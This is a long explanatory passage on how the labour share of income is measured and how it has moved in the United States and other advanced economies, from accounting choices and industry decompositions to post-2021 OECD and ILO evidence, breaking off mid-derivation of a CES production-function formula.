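Koh and colleagues found no significant trend in the corporate labour share between 1975 and 2010 under the old accounting rules. But a rough calculation for slightly different years still leaves some decline. Corporate investment in intellectual property was 6.9% of corporate value added in 2018. Subtracting that much from value added would raise the 2017 corporate labour share from 57.9% to about 62%. The 1978 share was 62.9%, and it would also be higher under the old rules, because corporations were already paying for research. The accounting change explains a large part of the corporate decline since the late 1970s, but not all of it.

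Karabarbounis defends the current rule of counting software as investment, arguing that a program a firm uses for years is an asset like a machine and that leaving it out would understate what the economy produces. The same argument applies to spending that statisticians still treat as a running cost, such as advertising and training. Karabarbounis expects that counting this spending as investment would make the labour share fall further, because the spending has been growing relative to output and probably adds little to pay.

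Koh and colleagues question a different step, the assignment of all the added income to capital. Founders and employees often accept low salaries in exchange for shares, so part of what a company's software earns is delayed payment for their work. Koh and colleagues cite a survey in which founders and employees of early-stage start-ups held 52% of the company on average. If part of the income from intellectual property belongs to labour, the labour share fell by less than the current accounts imply, even with software counted as investment. How much less depends on contracts that the national accounts don't record.

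### Leaving investment out altogether

Some economists would treat all investment as a cost, so that it no longer matters whether software counts as investment. *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share* (Atkeson, 2020) examines how different assumptions about investment in intangible capital affect the share. As Grossman and Oberfield describe the method, capital's income is what corporations pay out to investors plus corporate taxes, and the labour share is pay divided by the sum of pay and capital's income. The resulting share is low compared with the 1970s and 1980s but within the range of earlier decades.

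In the earlier example from Karabarbounis, leaving out investment raised the labour share from 60% to 75%. He objects that the share then depends on how much companies pay out in dividends, even if production and pay stay the same.

Barro (2020), in *Double-Counting of Investment*, avoids the problem with dividends by arguing that GDP counts a machine twice. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, lasts forever and earns $80 a year. GDP includes $1,000 when the machine is built and then $80 every year after that. At an interest rate of 8%, those future earnings are also worth $1,000 when the machine is built.

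Barro's alternative, permanent income, subtracts the investment needed to replace worn-out capital and to keep the capital stock growing as fast as the economy:

Permanent income = Y − (δ + g) × K

Permanent income is Y − (δ + g)K, where Y is GDP, K is the value of the capital stock, δ is the depreciation rate and g is the economy's long-run growth rate. If Y is 100, K is 250, δ is 5% and g is 3%, permanent income is 80, and pay of 60 is again 75% of it. But (δ + g)K is the investment firms would need on a steady path, not what they invested this year, so a change in dividends leaves the share at 75%.

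Barro subtracts growth because, in his model, wages rise with technology and population without anybody saving, while income from capital rises only if owners reinvest some of it. Owners who want their income to keep pace with wages therefore cannot consume all of it. Barro finds that the American labour share is reasonably stable when measured against permanent income. In his summary on the economics site VoxEU, he estimates that GDP overstates the potential for consumption by 28%.

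Correcting a constant overstatement of 28% would raise the labour share without changing its trend. Because Barro holds g fixed at 3.1%, his series can depart from the usual trend only if depreciation or the ratio of capital to output changes. Much of the stability in his labour share therefore comes from the rise in depreciation that Bridgman and Rognlie measured. His choice of g is also debatable. He takes it from real GDP growth since 1948, which includes growth in the number of workers, so part of the future pay that his method sets against capital income will go to people who have not started work.

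### Housing, government and taxes

Housing produces a lot of income but employs very few people. Statisticians credit homeowners with the rent they would pay if they were tenants, and almost all of this rent counts as capital income. In Karabarbounis's industry figures for 1987 to 2021, labour receives about 64% of income across all industries, and removing real estate would raise that to about 72%.

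Housing also affects the trend. Across the large advanced economies, Rognlie finds that housing's contribution to capital's net share rose from roughly 3 percentage points in 1950 to nearly 10 in 2010, while the rest of capital's share ended slightly lower. In his US figures, labour's share of net income outside housing was about 77% in the 1950s and 79% in the 2000s.

Homes are unlike most other capital because many workers own one, and some of the imputed rent is a reward for the owners' own repairs and upkeep. Rognlie warns that rent control can also distort estimates of imputed rent. Karabarbounis accepts that these estimates may be inaccurate, but he would keep housing in the total because the labour share need not divide households into workers and capitalists. Removing housing reduces the fall in the whole-economy share since 1946 from about 6.5 points to 4.5. Since 1996 the share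 has fallen at a similar rate either way, by 2.0 points a decade without housing and 1.8 with it. The official and corporate shares for the United States both exclude owner-occupied housing, but corporate figures for some other countries include housing.

Government has the opposite effect. It does not sell most of its services, so statisticians value them at cost, as pay plus depreciation. Its net profit is therefore zero by construction, and its labour share is high, about 81% in the industry figures. Leaving it out lowers the overall share by about three points and increases the fall since 1946 to 8.4 points. Economists studying production have good reason to leave government out, because it does not choose workers and equipment to maximise profit, but those studying how income reaches people have reason to keep it, because public employees' pay is income too. Karabarbounis also tries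 a compromise that credits government buildings and equipment with the return that private capital earns, although nobody knows the right rate for assets such as roads and warships. The compromise reduces the fall to 5.1 points.

Taxes on production include sales and excise taxes, property taxes, vehicle licence fees and import duties. Leaving them in the denominator makes the labour share sensitive to tax policy. If these taxes are 7% of GDP and labour gets 61.9% of the rest, pay is 57.6% of GDP. If higher import duties raise these taxes to 8% of GDP, pay falls to 56.9% of GDP, though workers and owners still divide the rest in the same proportions.

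The BLS assigns property and vehicle taxes to capital, which Karabarbounis finds unpersuasive because a firm with more workers usually needs more space and more vehicles. The treatment has had little effect on US trends, and Bridgman found its effect on the corporate share between 1975 and 2011 negligible. But in Sweden, removing production taxes from output eliminates the fall in the labour share since 1980.

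Measured output also depends on where companies record their profits. American multinationals record some of theirs in low-tax countries by moving ownership of patents and software to foreign subsidiaries. Karabarbounis cites an estimate by Fatih Guvenen and three co-authors that counting these profits as American output would add almost a percentage point to the fall in the labour share between 1987 and 2008. Unlike most other corrections, this one makes the decline larger.

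All these choices matter most for comparisons with the 1940s and 1950s. Between 1996 and 2022, all six of Karabarbounis's gross measures fell, by 1.8 to 3.3 points a decade. The table gives the approximate effect of each choice in the United States. The rows overlap, especially the first three, so their effects cannot be added together.

| Change to the denominator | Level of the labour share | Fall in the labour share |
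|---|---|---|
| Subtract depreciation | Up 14 points (2019) | Corporations, 1975–2011: 6% instead of 9% |
| Treat intellectual property as a running cost | Up 2.5 points (2017) | Private industries, 1947–2017: a rise of 0.8 points instead of a fall of 1.3 |
| Subtract all investment | Up 15 points (Karabarbounis's example) | Smaller over the long run, but the share is still low compared with the 1970s |
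| Leave out housing | Up about 7 points (all real estate, 1987–2021) | Whole economy since 1946: 4.5 points instead of 6.5 |
| Leave out government | Down about 3 points (1987–2021) | Whole economy since 1946: 8.4 points instead of 6.5 |
| Credit government capital with a return | Down | Whole economy since 1946: 5.1 points instead of 6.5 |
| Remove taxes on production | Up 4.6 points (2019) | Corporations, 1975–2011: almost no change |
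| Add profits recorded abroad | Down | 1987–2008: almost 1 point larger |

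## The United States record from 1929 to 2019

Whether the American labour share is falling faster than it used to depends on the years compared. Karabarbounis used six measures of the labour share, which differ in how they treat the self-employed, housing and government. He fitted a straight line to each measure in four successive periods, and the table gives the slopes in percentage points per decade.

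| Points per decade | 1929–45 | 1946–70 | 1971–95 | 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, same-share rule | +3.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Whole economy, proprietors earn the same as employees | −3.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| Without housing | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Without government | +3.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| With a return on government capital | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
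| Corporations | −3.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Median | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

The median fall has become steeper in each period since the war. The figures for 1929–45 cannot serve as a baseline, because the measures differ even on the direction of change. Government accounted for about a fifth of GDP around the end of the war, and its labour share dropped sharply, so the trend depends on whether it is included. The count of self-employed people is also doubtful. The national accounts show it rising in the early 1930s while the number of employed people fell by roughly a quarter. Even after Karabarbounis corrected the count with estimates by the economic historian Robert Margo, the measure that depends on it still spikes in those years.

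Employees' compensation rose from 49.5% of gross domestic income in 1929 to 58.4% in 1970, according to *Shares of gross domestic income* from FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This measure requires no estimate of self-employed people's labour income, but part of its rise only reflects the move from self-employment to payroll jobs.

Unlike the medians, which follow a gradual pattern, the corporate labour share was flat for half a century after the war and then fell by 3.3 points a decade. This is the steepest recent fall of the six, though part of it is owners' pay reported as profit. Karabarbounis attributes most of the difference between the corporate and whole-economy measures to composition. Corporations pay a larger share of their income to labour than the rest of the economy does, and their share of GDP grew by almost ten points between 1929 and 1970,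 which raised the economy-wide labour share even though the corporate labour share did not rise.

### What the years after 2019 do to the last period

Karabarbounis's last period ends in 2022, so it includes 2020–2022, three of the years that the baseline is meant to test. Including them flattens the trend only slightly. In FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which carries the American series of the Penn World Table, an international database, a straight-line trend falls by 1.9 percentage points a decade for 1996–2019 and by 1.7 for 1996–2022. The share jumped in 2020, stayed well above the 1996–2019 trend line in 2021 and returned to it only in 2022.

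Comparing only the first and last years gives the opposite impression. In the same series, the share fell by 1.5 points from 1996 to 2019 and by 3.1 points from 1996 to 2022, so adding three years roughly doubles the fall. The fitted line depends less on the last year because it uses every year in between.

### When the share fell

A larger problem with the figure of 2.2 points a decade is that it averages a flat stretch and a steep fall. According to Liberty Street Economics, the official BLS series hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century, then declined from the early 2000s, with a particularly sharp drop during the global financial crisis.

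The labour share was only loosely stable in the earlier decades. According to a 2017 Bureau of Labor Statistics release, it was 65.8% in early 1947 and 62.8% at the end of 2000, and ranged from 60.4% to 66.4% in between. It was 64.3% in the first quarter of 2001 and first dropped below 60% in 2005. It was back at 60.4% at the end of 2008, but had fallen to 56.7% two years later and reached a low of 56.0% at the end of 2011. By the third quarter of 2016 it had recovered to 58.4%.

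Data revisions change these levels. The official share for 2010–12 averaged 58.3% in the data that Elsby and colleagues used in mid-2013, but about 57% in the 2017 release. The series therefore shows the timing of the fall more reliably than its exact size.

For the rest of the 2010s, newer releases report the labour share as an index that equals 100 in 2017. In FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, the index rose about 1%, from an average of 98.8 between the second quarter of 2014 and the second quarter of 2015 to 100.0 between the end of 2018 and the end of 2019. By the third quarter of 2026, it had fallen to 93.7.

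BLS also publishes an annual series, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, that divides labour costs by the sum of labour and capital costs. BLS scales its estimates of proprietors' pay and capital income so that they add up to what proprietors earned, which avoids the worst fault of the headline series. The next table compares this series with the others. The headline column averages the four quarters of each year in the 2017 release, which ends before 2019.

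| Percent | Employees' compensation ÷ gross domestic income | Whole economy, Penn World Table | BLS headline series | BLS share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 53.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | – |
| 1970 | 58.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 | – |
| 1987 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 67.8 |
| 1996 | 55.2 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 66.0 |
| 2001 | 56.5 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| 2010 | 53.0 | 58.6 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| 2019 | 53.3 | 59.2 | – | 61.2 |

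In 2001 every series was about as high as in 1987, or higher. They fell by 3.5 to 6.9 points over the next nine years, and none fell between 2010 and 2019. Almost all of the decline since the late 1980s therefore happened between 2001 and 2010. Any later fall would be an acceleration compared with the 2010s, but even a fast one may not exceed the 2001–10 rate, which was six points a decade in the Penn World Table series.

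### Why the start and end dates matter

Karabarbounis repeated the exercise with periods of equal length. For 1971–95 the median of the six measures falls by 1.1 points a decade. For 1976–99 it falls by 0.1. Shifting the window by four or five years removes nearly the whole trend, because 1971 was close to a peak and 1995 close to a trough, while by 1999 the share was rising in the technology boom. The neighbouring periods change too:

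| Median of six measures, points per decade | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of periods | 1929–45: −0.5 | 1946–70: −0.3 | 1971–95: −1.1 | 1996–2022: −2.2 |
| Second set of periods | 1929–51: −0.9 | 1952–75: +0.1 | 1976–99: −0.1 | 2000–22: −2.6 |

In the first set, the decline in the labour share accelerates over seventy years, while in the second the share changes little until 2000 and then drops. The second reading fits the year-by-year figures better.

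Comparing single years can be even more misleading. Under the same-share rule, the American labour share was 9.1 points lower in 2022 than in 1946, but only 1.0 point lower than in 1929.

The business cycle also makes any trend harder to identify. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share fell by an average of 1.3 points in the three quarters after each of the six recessions before 2017, as output recovered before pay did, and then levelled out. A period that starts late in a boom and ends early in a recovery will therefore tend to show a decline even if there is no underlying trend. In the expansions after the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, the share fell more steeply than in earlier cycles and, according to Liberty Street Economics, did not rebound meaningfully later.

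Comparing years at the same point in the business cycle removes some of the cycle's effect. Liberty Street Economics divides the record into cycles that start in 1979, 1989, 2000, 2007 and 2019, so the two recessions of the early 1980s fall within one cycle. The labour share in the Penn World Table was 62.3%, 61.2%, 63.7%, 60.3% and 59.2% in those years. It fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points a decade over the whole forty years, but by 4.9 points a decade between 2000 and 2007 and 0.9 between 2007 and 2019. The decline is uneven whichever peaks are compared, though the 2000–07 rate overstates the underlying speed. The share was unusually high in 2000, partly because employees were cashing in stock options at the top of the boom.

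### Which industries fell

Karabarbounis also compared 20 industries, subtracting each one's average labour share in 1987–2003 from its average in 2005–21. The differences are total changes, not rates per decade. He calculated them twice, once with value added from accounts that BLS and the BEA produce jointly, and once after removing taxes on production. The table shows 12 of the industries.

| Industry | Share of value added, % | Average labour share, % | Change, points | Change without production taxes, points |
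|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 4.7 | 65.9 | −14.3 | −16.7 |
| Mining and oil | 1.4 | 33.5 | −13.9 | −15.1 |
| Manufacturing | 13.8 | 55.9 | −11.6 | −11.6 |
| Construction | 4.1 | 83.2 | −8.7 | −9.1 |
| Information | 4.6 | 42.8 | −7.3 | −8.3 |
| Retail trade | 5.1 | 78.2 | −7.1 | −5.1 |
| Government | 17.3 | 61.4 | −7.1 | −9.4 |
| Professional and business services | 6.4 | 81.7 | −6.1 | −6.5 |
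| Health | 6.5 | 89.2 | −5.1 | −5.6 |
| Finance | 6.8 | 58.6 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Real estate | 12.5 | 7.8 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Utilities | 1.7 | 28.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 |

The labour share fell in 16 of the 20 industries. It rose only in utilities, agriculture, arts and entertainment, and a miscellaneous group called other services. The average fall, weighted by size, was 6.1 points, or 6.6 without production taxes.

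Each industry's contribution to that average is its own change multiplied by its share of value added. Manufacturing contributed about 1.6 of the 6.1 points and wholesale trade about 0.7, so together they accounted for more than a third of the decline, though they made up less than a fifth of the economy. Government contributed another 1.2 points, but this figure is less reliable because the income from public buildings and equipment is imputed in these accounts. Excluding government makes little difference to the average decline, which was 5.9 points for private industries alone.

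Elsby and colleagues found a decline in far fewer industries. Between 1987 and 2011, the share of value added paid to employees fell by 10.3 percentage points in durable-goods manufacturing and by 21.8 points in non-durable goods, such as food and chemicals. It rose slightly in professional services and in education and health, whereas it fell in both sectors in Karabarbounis's data.

The main difference is that Elsby and colleagues counted only employees' pay, while Karabarbounis's industry figures add pay for the self-employed at the rates that similar employees earn. This adjustment, which resembles the one in the official series, probably accounts for some of the breadth of the decline in his figures. His data also run ten years longer. The large falls in manufacturing appear in both studies, so they do not depend on how self-employment is treated.

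### Changes within industries and movement between them

An economy's labour share is the average of its industries' shares, weighted by their value added. It can fall because industries pay out less of their income to workers, or because activity moves to industries that have always paid out less. A shift-share decomposition separates the two. Take an invented economy with two industries:

| | Manufacturing | Services | Whole economy |
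|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value added, before | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of value added, after | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Labour share, before | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| Labour share, after | 60% | 58% | 58.6% |

The economy's labour share falls by 5.4 points. To find the part that happened within industries, multiply the change in each industry's labour share by its average weight over the two dates:

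0.35 × (−10) + 0.65 × (−2) = −4.8 points

To find the part that came from movement between industries, multiply the change in each industry's weight by its average labour share:

65 × (−0.10) + 59 × (+0.10) = −0.6 points

The two parts add up to −5.4, so almost nine-tenths of the fall happened within industries. The within-industry part, −4.8, is the average of −5.2 using the old weights and −4.4 using the new ones. Elsby and colleagues, who used this method, report that the choice of weights makes no material difference to their results.

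They found that employees' share of US nonfarm business income fell by 3.8 percentage points between 1987 and 2011, with 3.6 points coming from changes within industries and 0.1 from movement between them (the remainder is rounding). Manufacturing's share of value added fell by about seven points, but much of the activity went to professional services, education and health, where labour's share is as high or higher. Karabarbounis, using a broader measure and a longer period, also attributes roughly 100% of the decline to changes within industries. Liberty Street Economics finds the same for 1999–2004 and 2007–12, the periods around the two recessions in which the share fell most.

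Employees' share of income barely changed between 1948 and 1987, rising from 56.8% to 57.4%. Elsby and colleagues found that changes within industries would have raised it by 3.5 points, while movement between industries would have lowered it by 2.7. Manufacturing, which paid a large part of its income to employees, shrank from about 33% of value added to 20%, and finance, which paid them little, grew from 13% to 20%. Meanwhile, employees' share of income within education and health rose from 50% to 84%. Elsby and colleagues regard the constancy of the labour share, which Keynes called a miracle, as largely a coincidence of these offsetting changes.

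The later decline happened within industries, so the shift from factories to services cannot explain it. However, the decomposition is limited because it treats each industry as a single unit. If sales move from a retailer that spends most of its income on staff to one that spends little, the fall in labour's share counts as a change within retailing, even if neither firm has changed how it pays or operates.

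## The record in other advanced economies

The labour share has fallen in most rich countries, but much of Europe's decline came in the 1980s, two decades before the American one. Economists disagree about how much of the decline outside the United States took place in ordinary businesses and how much reflects the growing weight of housing.

Karabarbounis made the widest comparison, using Penn World Table data for countries with at least 25 years of figures. His measure covers the whole economy, including housing and government, and generally applies the same-share rule to the self-employed. He estimated each country's trend up to 2019 with four statistical methods and took the median estimate.

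| Period | Countries | Share of world GDP | Median change, points | Middle half of countries | Average weighted by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2019 | 16 | 39% | −8.6 | −13.4 to −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 1980–2019 | 27 | 52% | −6.7 | −9.7 to −2.4 | −5.9 |
| 1995–2019 | 57 | 85% | −2.5 | −4.9 to +0.9 | −2.6 |

The median falls are about 1.8, 1.7 and 1.0 points a decade, so the decline looks slower since 1995, whereas in the United States it became steeper. But part of the apparent slowdown may come from the 30 countries that appear only in the last row. At least a quarter of the countries in that row had a rising share.

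Karabarbounis also looked separately at the world's 16 largest economies. The labour share fell in 13 of them: the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan, South Korea, China, India, Mexico and Thailand. It rose in Britain, Brazil and Russia. He found no obvious link between these declines and a country's location, its level of development or how high its labour share had been.

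### A five-point fall in the corporate share

The best-known estimate of a worldwide decline is by Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*. They assembled accounts covering 59 countries from 1975 to 2012, partly from previously undigitized printed volumes, and concentrated on the corporate sector.

Averaging labour shares across countries is difficult because countries enter the records at different dates. If a country with a low labour share enters in 1990, a simple average falls that year even if no country's share has changed. Karabarbounis and Neiman removed each country's average level before combining the data, and weighted countries by the size of their corporate sectors in dollars. They estimated that the global corporate labour share fell from about 64% in 1975 to about 59% in 2012.

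The labour share fell in 42 of the 59 countries. The trend was statistically significant in 46 countries, downward in 37 and upward in nine. Among the eight largest economies, only Britain had no significant fall. *Trends in Factor Shares*, a later summary of the same work, reports declines in all the Scandinavian countries. However, Karabarbounis's 2023 figures for the whole economy show a decline in only three of the four countries he counts as Scandinavian.

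In the smaller group of countries with industry data, more than 90% of the fall happened within industries, as in the United States since 1987. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods.

### What counts as a corporation abroad

The main objection to this result is that countries define the corporate sector differently. In American statistics, it includes only legally organised companies that must file corporate tax returns. Most other countries follow the United Nations' accounting rules, which also include cooperatives, some partnerships and other businesses that operate independently of their owners. Gutiérrez and Piton (2020) point out in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* that many of these bodies own housing or include self-employed people, so corporate figures from abroad are still affected by housing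 and self-employment, the two problems researchers had used corporate data to avoid.

France is the clearest case of housing being counted in the corporate sector. Its social landlords, which let homes at controlled rents, own about 15% of the country's housing, and French statisticians classify them as corporations. In 2015 dwellings made up 30% of the French corporate sector's fixed assets, not counting land, compared with 17% in Germany, 11% in Britain, 10% in Italy and Canada, 6% in Japan and 1% in the United States.

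Labour receives about 6% of value added in housing, compared with about 66% in the rest of the corporate sector. If housing grows from 5% to 10% of corporate value added, the corporate labour share falls from 63% to 60%, even though no business has changed how it divides its income.

The treatment of the self-employed causes a similar error. Where the accounts place them in the corporate sector but record no wage for them, the income from their work is counted as profit. In Italy they contribute as much as 15% of corporate hours. Gutiérrez and Piton cite a note by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, which found that this problem affects 23 of 30 European economies.

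Their main remedy is to use industry accounts instead of corporate-sector data. Their measure covers the business sector from 1970 to 2015, excluding real estate, farming, health, education and government. They assume that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same industry. The labour share was lower in 2015 than in 1970 in the United States and Canada, slightly lower in France, and higher in Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Across 33 advanced economies other than the United States, it was 0.4 percentage points higher. In contrast, Karabarbounis and Neiman's corporate series falls by 8.6 points for a similar group between 1975 and 2012.

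### Where the two results part

Gutiérrez and Piton break down the difference between their results and Karabarbounis and Neiman's figures for employees' pay in the whole economy. The table groups some of their steps together. The first column gives the original change from 1975 for most countries, 1980 for Germany and Italy, and 1987 for Britain, to 2011 or 2012. Each of the next five columns gives the effect of one alteration, and the last gives the change from 1970 to 2015 (2014 for Canada).

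| Percentage points | Employees' pay, whole economy | Add the self-employed | Leave out farms, government, health and education | Leave out real estate | Change the dates | Use other data | Business sector without real estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | −5.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +1.0 | −12.1 |
| France | −1.3 | −9.6 | −1.3 | +4.9 | +4.0 | +1.5 | −1.8 |
| Germany | −4.8 | −3.2 | +1.2 | +4.6 | +6.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
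| Italy | −6.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +4.1 | +3.3 |
| Japan | −2.9 | −6.4 | +0.6 | +3.5 | +8.7 | +0.8 | +4.4 |
| Britain | +0.1 | +4.4 | −3.4 | +3.8 | −3.3 | +3.7 | +5.2 |
| United States | −3.2 | −4.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.9 | +4.7 | −7.4 |
| Advanced economies without the United States | −3.3 | −3.8 | −1.5 | +3.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 | +0.4 |

In Italy, leaving out real estate is enough to cancel the original decline. In Germany and Japan, the choice of dates matters more than housing. Removing the date effects from the last column gives a rough estimate of the change in the labour share of business outside real estate over Karabarbounis and Neiman's own periods. The share then falls by about 3.5 points in Germany, 4.3 in Japan, 5.8 in France and 8.4 in Canada, and still rises in Italy and Britain. For the advanced economies as a group, excluding the United States, it falls by a little over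 one point.

The dates matter so much because the labour share outside the United States rose and then fell. In Gutiérrez and Piton's series for the advanced economies, it climbed through the 1970s and dropped in the 1980s, returning to its 1970 level by 1990. It then fell slightly until the financial crisis and recovered afterwards. The rise and fall were largest in continental Europe and Japan, which relied heavily on imported oil and had rigid labour markets.

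The usual account of this episode starts with the oil shocks and the slowdown in productivity growth. Wages kept rising at close to their earlier pace, faster than productivity and prices combined, which squeezed profits. Over the following years firms used less labour, which raised unemployment and restored capital's share. Gutiérrez and Piton find that, in the countries with suitable data, changes in the cost of imported commodities are associated with a rise and fall of about two points in the labour share between 1970 and 1990. A series that begins in 1975 or 1980 starts when the share was unusually high, so part of the long-run decline it shows is a return to normal.

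Starting in 1970 is better for judging whether the share has left its earlier range, since Gutiérrez and Piton report that it had been stable over the previous two decades. But the starting year doesn't settle the disagreement with Karabarbounis's later work, because his 16-country comparison also begins in 1970 and shows the largest fall of his three comparisons. Housing accounted for about four points on average in Gutiérrez and Piton's breakdown, so it could explain roughly half of his 8.6-point median fall. The rest must come from the mix of countries, the other industries he includes and his treatment of the self-employed.

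Britain is the exception in every version, but the size of its rise is uncertain. Employees' pay hardly changed as a share of the economy between 1987 and 2011. Counting the self-employed adds 4.4 points, but that figure depends on the same-wage rule, which distorted the official American series. An error in the other direction makes the recorded British share too low. The number of British people working through their own companies grew by 7% a year between 2000 and 2014, and many in well-paid fields took dividends instead of wages, much as owners of American S corporations relabelled pay as profit.

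The results also depend on which version of the data is used, which is another reason for caution. Two successive changes of data raised the Japanese result by 6.2 points and then lowered it by 5.4. These changes nearly cancel out, but each is larger than the 4.4-point rise that Gutiérrez and Piton finally report.

One of Karabarbounis's two answers to the housing objection is that most countries are unlikely to have had the same changes in housing, so a shift in composition cannot explain such a widespread decline. But in the table, leaving out real estate raised the result by between 3.5 and 7.7 points in France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, and Rognlie's net figures for the seven largest advanced economies also show a growing contribution from housing.

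His other answer is more persuasive. He would keep housing in the labour share anyway, so he sees no reason to prefer the American definition of a corporation. Gutiérrez and Piton accept that housing matters for the distribution of income across a whole economy, but argue that it is no evidence of how businesses divide their output between workers and owners. In France, rent can take a growing part of national income while factories pay out a steady share of their income to workers.

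The disagreement almost disappears after 1995. In the affected western European countries, the corporate labour share fell by 0.5 points between 1995 and 2015 before any correction. Gutiérrez and Piton's second method, which corrects the corporate accounts directly, adds one to two points for housing and 1.2 to 4.2 points for self-employment. With or without these corrections, western Europe had no decline over those two decades comparable with the American one.

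The United States and the European Union differ most in manufacturing, where the labour share fell sharply in the United States and stayed largely stable across the EU. Gutiérrez and Piton checked the European figure against firms' accounts in 16 countries and found the same stability. They conclude that computers, robots and cheaper equipment are poor explanations by themselves, since these spread through Europe as well. Karabarbounis instead argues for a common cause, because the share has fallen in countries as different as India, Korea, France and the United States. His argument is stronger for the whole period since 1980 than for the years since 2000, when the American share fell fastest and the western European share held up.

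### After the inflation of 2021–23

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, publishes global estimates for recent years. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) describes the ILO's measure as employees' compensation plus the labour income of the self-employed, divided by GDP. In September 2024 the ILO put the global share at 52.3% in 2022 and estimated that it stayed there in 2023 and 2024, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024). That was 0.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level and 1.6 points below its level two decades earlier. More than a third of the fall therefore came in the three years after 2019, and the share did not recover as inflation eased.

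UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) describes the same decline as a gap of five percentage points between growth in output per hour (58%) and growth in labour income (53%) from 2004 to 2024. These figures imply that the labour share fell by about 3% of its original level (1.53/1.58 = 0.968), not by five points. A 3% fall from the original share of 53.9% is close to the 1.6 points that the ILO reports. The ILO's current series runs to 2025, but it consists of modelled estimates dated May of that year, so it cannot show what happened in late 2025 or in 2026.

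More recent evidence for the rich countries comes from the OECD (2026), an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy economies, in its annual *Employment Outlook*. It does not publish labour shares there, but it compares unit labour costs with unit profits, from which the direction of the share follows. Each is an amount of income divided by real GDP: employees' compensation in the first case and gross operating surplus, which includes depreciation and rent, in the second. Together with taxes on production they add up to the price of a unit of output, so

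Employees' share of GDP = unit labour cost ÷ price of output

Suppose a unit of output sells for 100, of which 50 is pay, 40 profit and 10 tax. If unit labour costs rise by 5% while profit and tax per unit stay the same, the price becomes 102.5 and the employees' share rises from 50% to 51.2%.

In many countries, profits per unit of output contributed disproportionately to the rise in prices in 2021 and 2022, which pushed the employees' share down. Since about the start of 2023, unit labour costs have grown faster than unit profits in most OECD countries. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, unit labour costs rose by more than 5% in about three-quarters of the 29 countries that the OECD compared, while unit profits barely changed in most of them.

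The labour share's recovery was slowing even before energy prices jumped in 2026. On average across countries, unit labour costs grew slightly less in the year to the first quarter of 2026 than in the year before, while unit profits grew slightly more. In the euro area, the contribution of labour costs to domestic price growth has settled at about its pre-pandemic level. This is consistent with a labour share that fell during the inflation, then rose and is now roughly steady, although it does not establish the share's exact level.

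Workers' purchasing power has recovered less well. The OECD finds that real hourly wages in the first quarter of 2026 were still below their early 2021 level in a third of its member countries. It forecasts that Italy's real hourly wages will be 6.1% below that level in 2027, the widest gap among the major economies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore (2026). Real wages can fall without lowering the labour share, because consumer prices include imported energy.

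Weak productivity growth also supports the labour share in Europe. The OECD attributes part of the euro area's weakness to labour hoarding, where firms keep staff although they expect to produce less. In the first quarter of 2026, hoarding was lower than a year earlier in two-thirds of the European Union countries the OECD studied, but it was still above its pre-pandemic level in two-thirds of the countries studied. If firms continue to shed hoarded workers, output per hour should rise and the labour share could fall without any cut in hourly pay.

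In the United States, by contrast, the OECD finds that labour costs contribute less to price growth than they did before the pandemic, and that the contribution of profits is increasing. The American labour share then fell to a record low of 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The euro area as a whole had no comparable fall up to the first quarter of 2026. Individual countries may have had one, since unit profits grew at least as fast as labour costs in a minority of OECD members. The OECD's comparison also ends before the quarter in which the American share fell by almost a percentage point.

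## Cheaper and more abundant capital

Equipment has become much cheaper relative to other goods since about 1980, and many economists suspect that this lowered the labour share. Cheaper equipment can either lower or raise the share, because firms use more machines, which raises total spending on capital, but pay less for each one, which reduces it. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ, determines which effect is larger.

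### The labour share of one firm

The Cobb–Douglas function fixes σ at one. A more general production function allows any constant value:

Y = [α × (A × K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × (B × H)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is output, K is capital and H is hours worked.
- α is the weight on capital, meaning its importance in production.
- A is capital-augmenting technology, which raises the work done by each unit of capital. B does the same for labour.

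Let W be hourly pay and R the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, and suppose a unit of output sells for $1. Under full competition, a firm adds capital until the last unit adds R to output. A firm with power over its prices stops earlier, because it has to cut its price to sell more. Its last unit of capital adds μ × R, where μ is the markup. If the firm also has power over wages, its last hour of labour adds μ × θ × W to output, where θ, the markdown factor, is the revenue that hour adds divided by W. Both μ and θ equal one under full competition.

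In this function the last unit of capital adds α × A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/K)^(1/σ) to output. Setting that equal to μR and rearranging gives

μRK ÷ Y = α^σ × (A ÷ (μR))^(σ−1)

The function also has constant returns to scale, so doubling capital and hours doubles output. This implies that capital and hours, each valued at what the last unit adds, account for all output: Y = μRK + μθWH. Dividing by Y and solving for WH ÷ Y gives the formula that Karabarbounis uses to compare explanations:

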